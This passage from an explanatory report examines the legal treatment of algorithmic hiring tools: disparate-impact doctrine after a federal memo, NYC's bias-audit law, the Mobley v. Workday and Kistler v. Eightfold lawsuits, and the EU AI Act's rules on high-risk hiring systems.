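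*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this view. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse practices that work as "built-in headwinds".

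The memo doesn't change the law that courts apply. It binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that ending the doctrine would take an act of Congress or a new Supreme Court decision. Employers will probably ask judges to adopt the memo's arguments.

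The four-fifths rule is in a weaker position because it comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, not the statute. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. If the Guidelines are withdrawn, auditors could still use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, but without the EEOC's support.

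### Correcting a gap lawfully

The memo also affects employers that want to fix a disparity. Title VII has long forbidden them to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, so the software company can't set a lower cutoff for women. It can change the model for everyone, but the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance.

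If courts agree, pymetrics' method of searching for a model that passed the four-fifths rule carries some legal risk. Removing the university from a model because it doesn't improve predictions of skill looks much safer, even if women's selection rate rises as a result. So an employer has good reason to collect evidence about job performance before changing a model, and to record why it made the change.

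### The states' response

On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains valid and enforceable under state and federal law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Several states have written the doctrine into their own law, and some have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines (DCI Consulting, *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*). New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules on 15 December 2025 (Sheppard Mullin, *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*).

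California comes closest to rewarding employers for testing. Its civil-rights regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an employer defends a discrimination claim, though they don't require an audit. Without such a rule, an employer may prefer not to test, because a bad result could become evidence against it. The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years.

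### Arbitrary preferences that harm no protected group

All of this leaves out the man from another university. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman ask whether someone like him has a moral complaint. They argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone by itself. A manager who likes candidates with neat handwriting chooses foolishly, but the people she rejects can apply elsewhere. When many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, one person can lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason, and Creel and Hellman think this exclusion is what wrongs that person.

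In the running example, a qualified graduate of another university has a 30% chance of reaching the shortlist. If ten employers decided separately with those odds, all ten would reject her about 3% of the time, but if they all used one tool that always gave her the same result, the figure would be 70%. Creel and Hellman suggest making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

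It's hard to treat exclusion as the only thing that matters, because a perfectly accurate tool shared by every employer would also exclude people who can't do the job everywhere they applied. Those people would be rejected for a good reason, which seems to set their case apart. But if the lack of a good reason matters when ten employers reject someone, it's hard to see why it shouldn't matter at all when one does.

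Creel and Hellman's view is easier to defend as a claim about degree. One arbitrary rejection may give an applicant a complaint too small to outweigh an employer's freedom to make some bad choices, but the complaint grows as her alternatives disappear. Hedden and Raghavan point out that shared rankings needn't reduce the number of people hired, but that doesn't answer her complaint, which is about whether she had a fair chance. US discrimination law recognises neither version of Creel and Hellman's claim unless a protected trait is involved.

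### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and states how many people's sex or race is unknown. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates. The rules don't cover age, disability, job performance or applicants' universities. They also set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with this law, although it may risk a lawsuit under another.

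Using the median as the cutoff makes results easy to compare, but it can hide a gap between groups because the same scores can produce a much lower ratio at a stricter cutoff. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could publish a ratio above 0.8 even though its interview decisions produce one well below 0.8.

The rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps new users, which have no records, and small employers, which may have too few applicants in some groups to calculate a meaningful rate. But pooling can also produce a good overall ratio while particular jobs have bad ones, as happened at pymetrics. An auditor could avoid this by also reporting the larger jobs separately, but the rules don't require it.

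Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have the final say and that it therefore has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

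The exemption assumes that a recruiter with the final say really makes the decision, but the experiments on biased recommendations give reason to doubt this. Employer discretion may also explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. A company with a bad result can stop using the tool or conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

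Mills reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective". The city had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the first two years. Staff misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline. City officials had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Mills reports that the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first fines, but the report doesn't name the employers or give the amounts.

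### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US lawsuit about these tools is against a vendor, Workday, rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform, often within minutes of applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

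Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't one of the employers that turned Mobley down. His lawyers argue that it acted as those employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this theory plausible because the employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. If the theory succeeds at trial, the company that built the model would be legally responsible for it. This matters because an employer often can't inspect a vendor's model or retrain it to correct a preference.

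In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Applying the lenient standard used at that stage, she decided that the applicants had enough in common to be notified and to join, mainly the question of whether Workday's recommendations put older people at a disadvantage. A court can reverse such a certification later. Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its software in the period. That figure doesn't show how many of the applications an algorithm scored or how many people sent them, though it is often quoted as a measure of the case.

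The Office of Legal Counsel's memo expressly excludes age claims, so the collective action doesn't depend on how courts treat the memo. However, an employer can defend a practice against an age claim by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, Sellers reports.

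The claim about employment gaps comes closest to testing the law on proxies. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. A gap can follow an illness, but also childcare, study or redundancy, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the software penalises gaps and that the penalty falls on disabled applicants. A correspondence test that changed only the dates on a résumé could establish that the software penalises gaps.

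None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools discriminate. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Workday denies wrongdoing and, according to Sellers, said in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That doesn't answer the claim about gaps, because work history is a qualification that can still act as a proxy for a protected trait.

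### Kistler v. Eightfold

In a second case, the plaintiffs are seeking access to the data without having to prove discrimination. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, concerns the company behind the Match Score model. According to Mills, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects information from sources such as social media profiles and uses it to score each applicant's chances. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells credit reports or background checks. Eightfold has denied scraping social media, and the court has not yet decided whether consumer reporting law applies.

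If it does, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would give applicants rights that discrimination law doesn't. Before an employer rejected someone on the basis of a report, it would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. They could then dispute mistakes. For example, an applicant could discover that a parser had misread her résumé and left out her degree, and have the error corrected.

The same rights would help much less against a preference for University A. An applicant would see only her own file, which names her university accurately, and couldn't compare her score with anyone else's. But thousands of disclosed files would be useful to a researcher or lawyer who collected them.

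### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates hiring tools before anyone has to prove harm. It classifies systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect and reduce them. As an exception to the usual privacy rules, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary for that purpose. Audits often lack data on which group each applicant belongs to, and this exception would help with that.

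The Act also requires human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose, but they are weaker on information because they do not clearly require that a recruiter see selection rates by group or a sample of rejected applications. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about the model's bias, but it still affected whom they chose.

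Other provisions may do more to expose a preference. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which employers must retain for at least six months. Public bodies such as Barcelona Activa must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. However, developers of hiring tools check their own compliance, and the Act doesn't require a published, independent audit, as New York does. Like US law, the Act addresses discrimination on protected grounds, so a developer could meet the duty on bias and still leave a preference for one university in place.

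The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so employers should check the amended Act for the date that applies to them.
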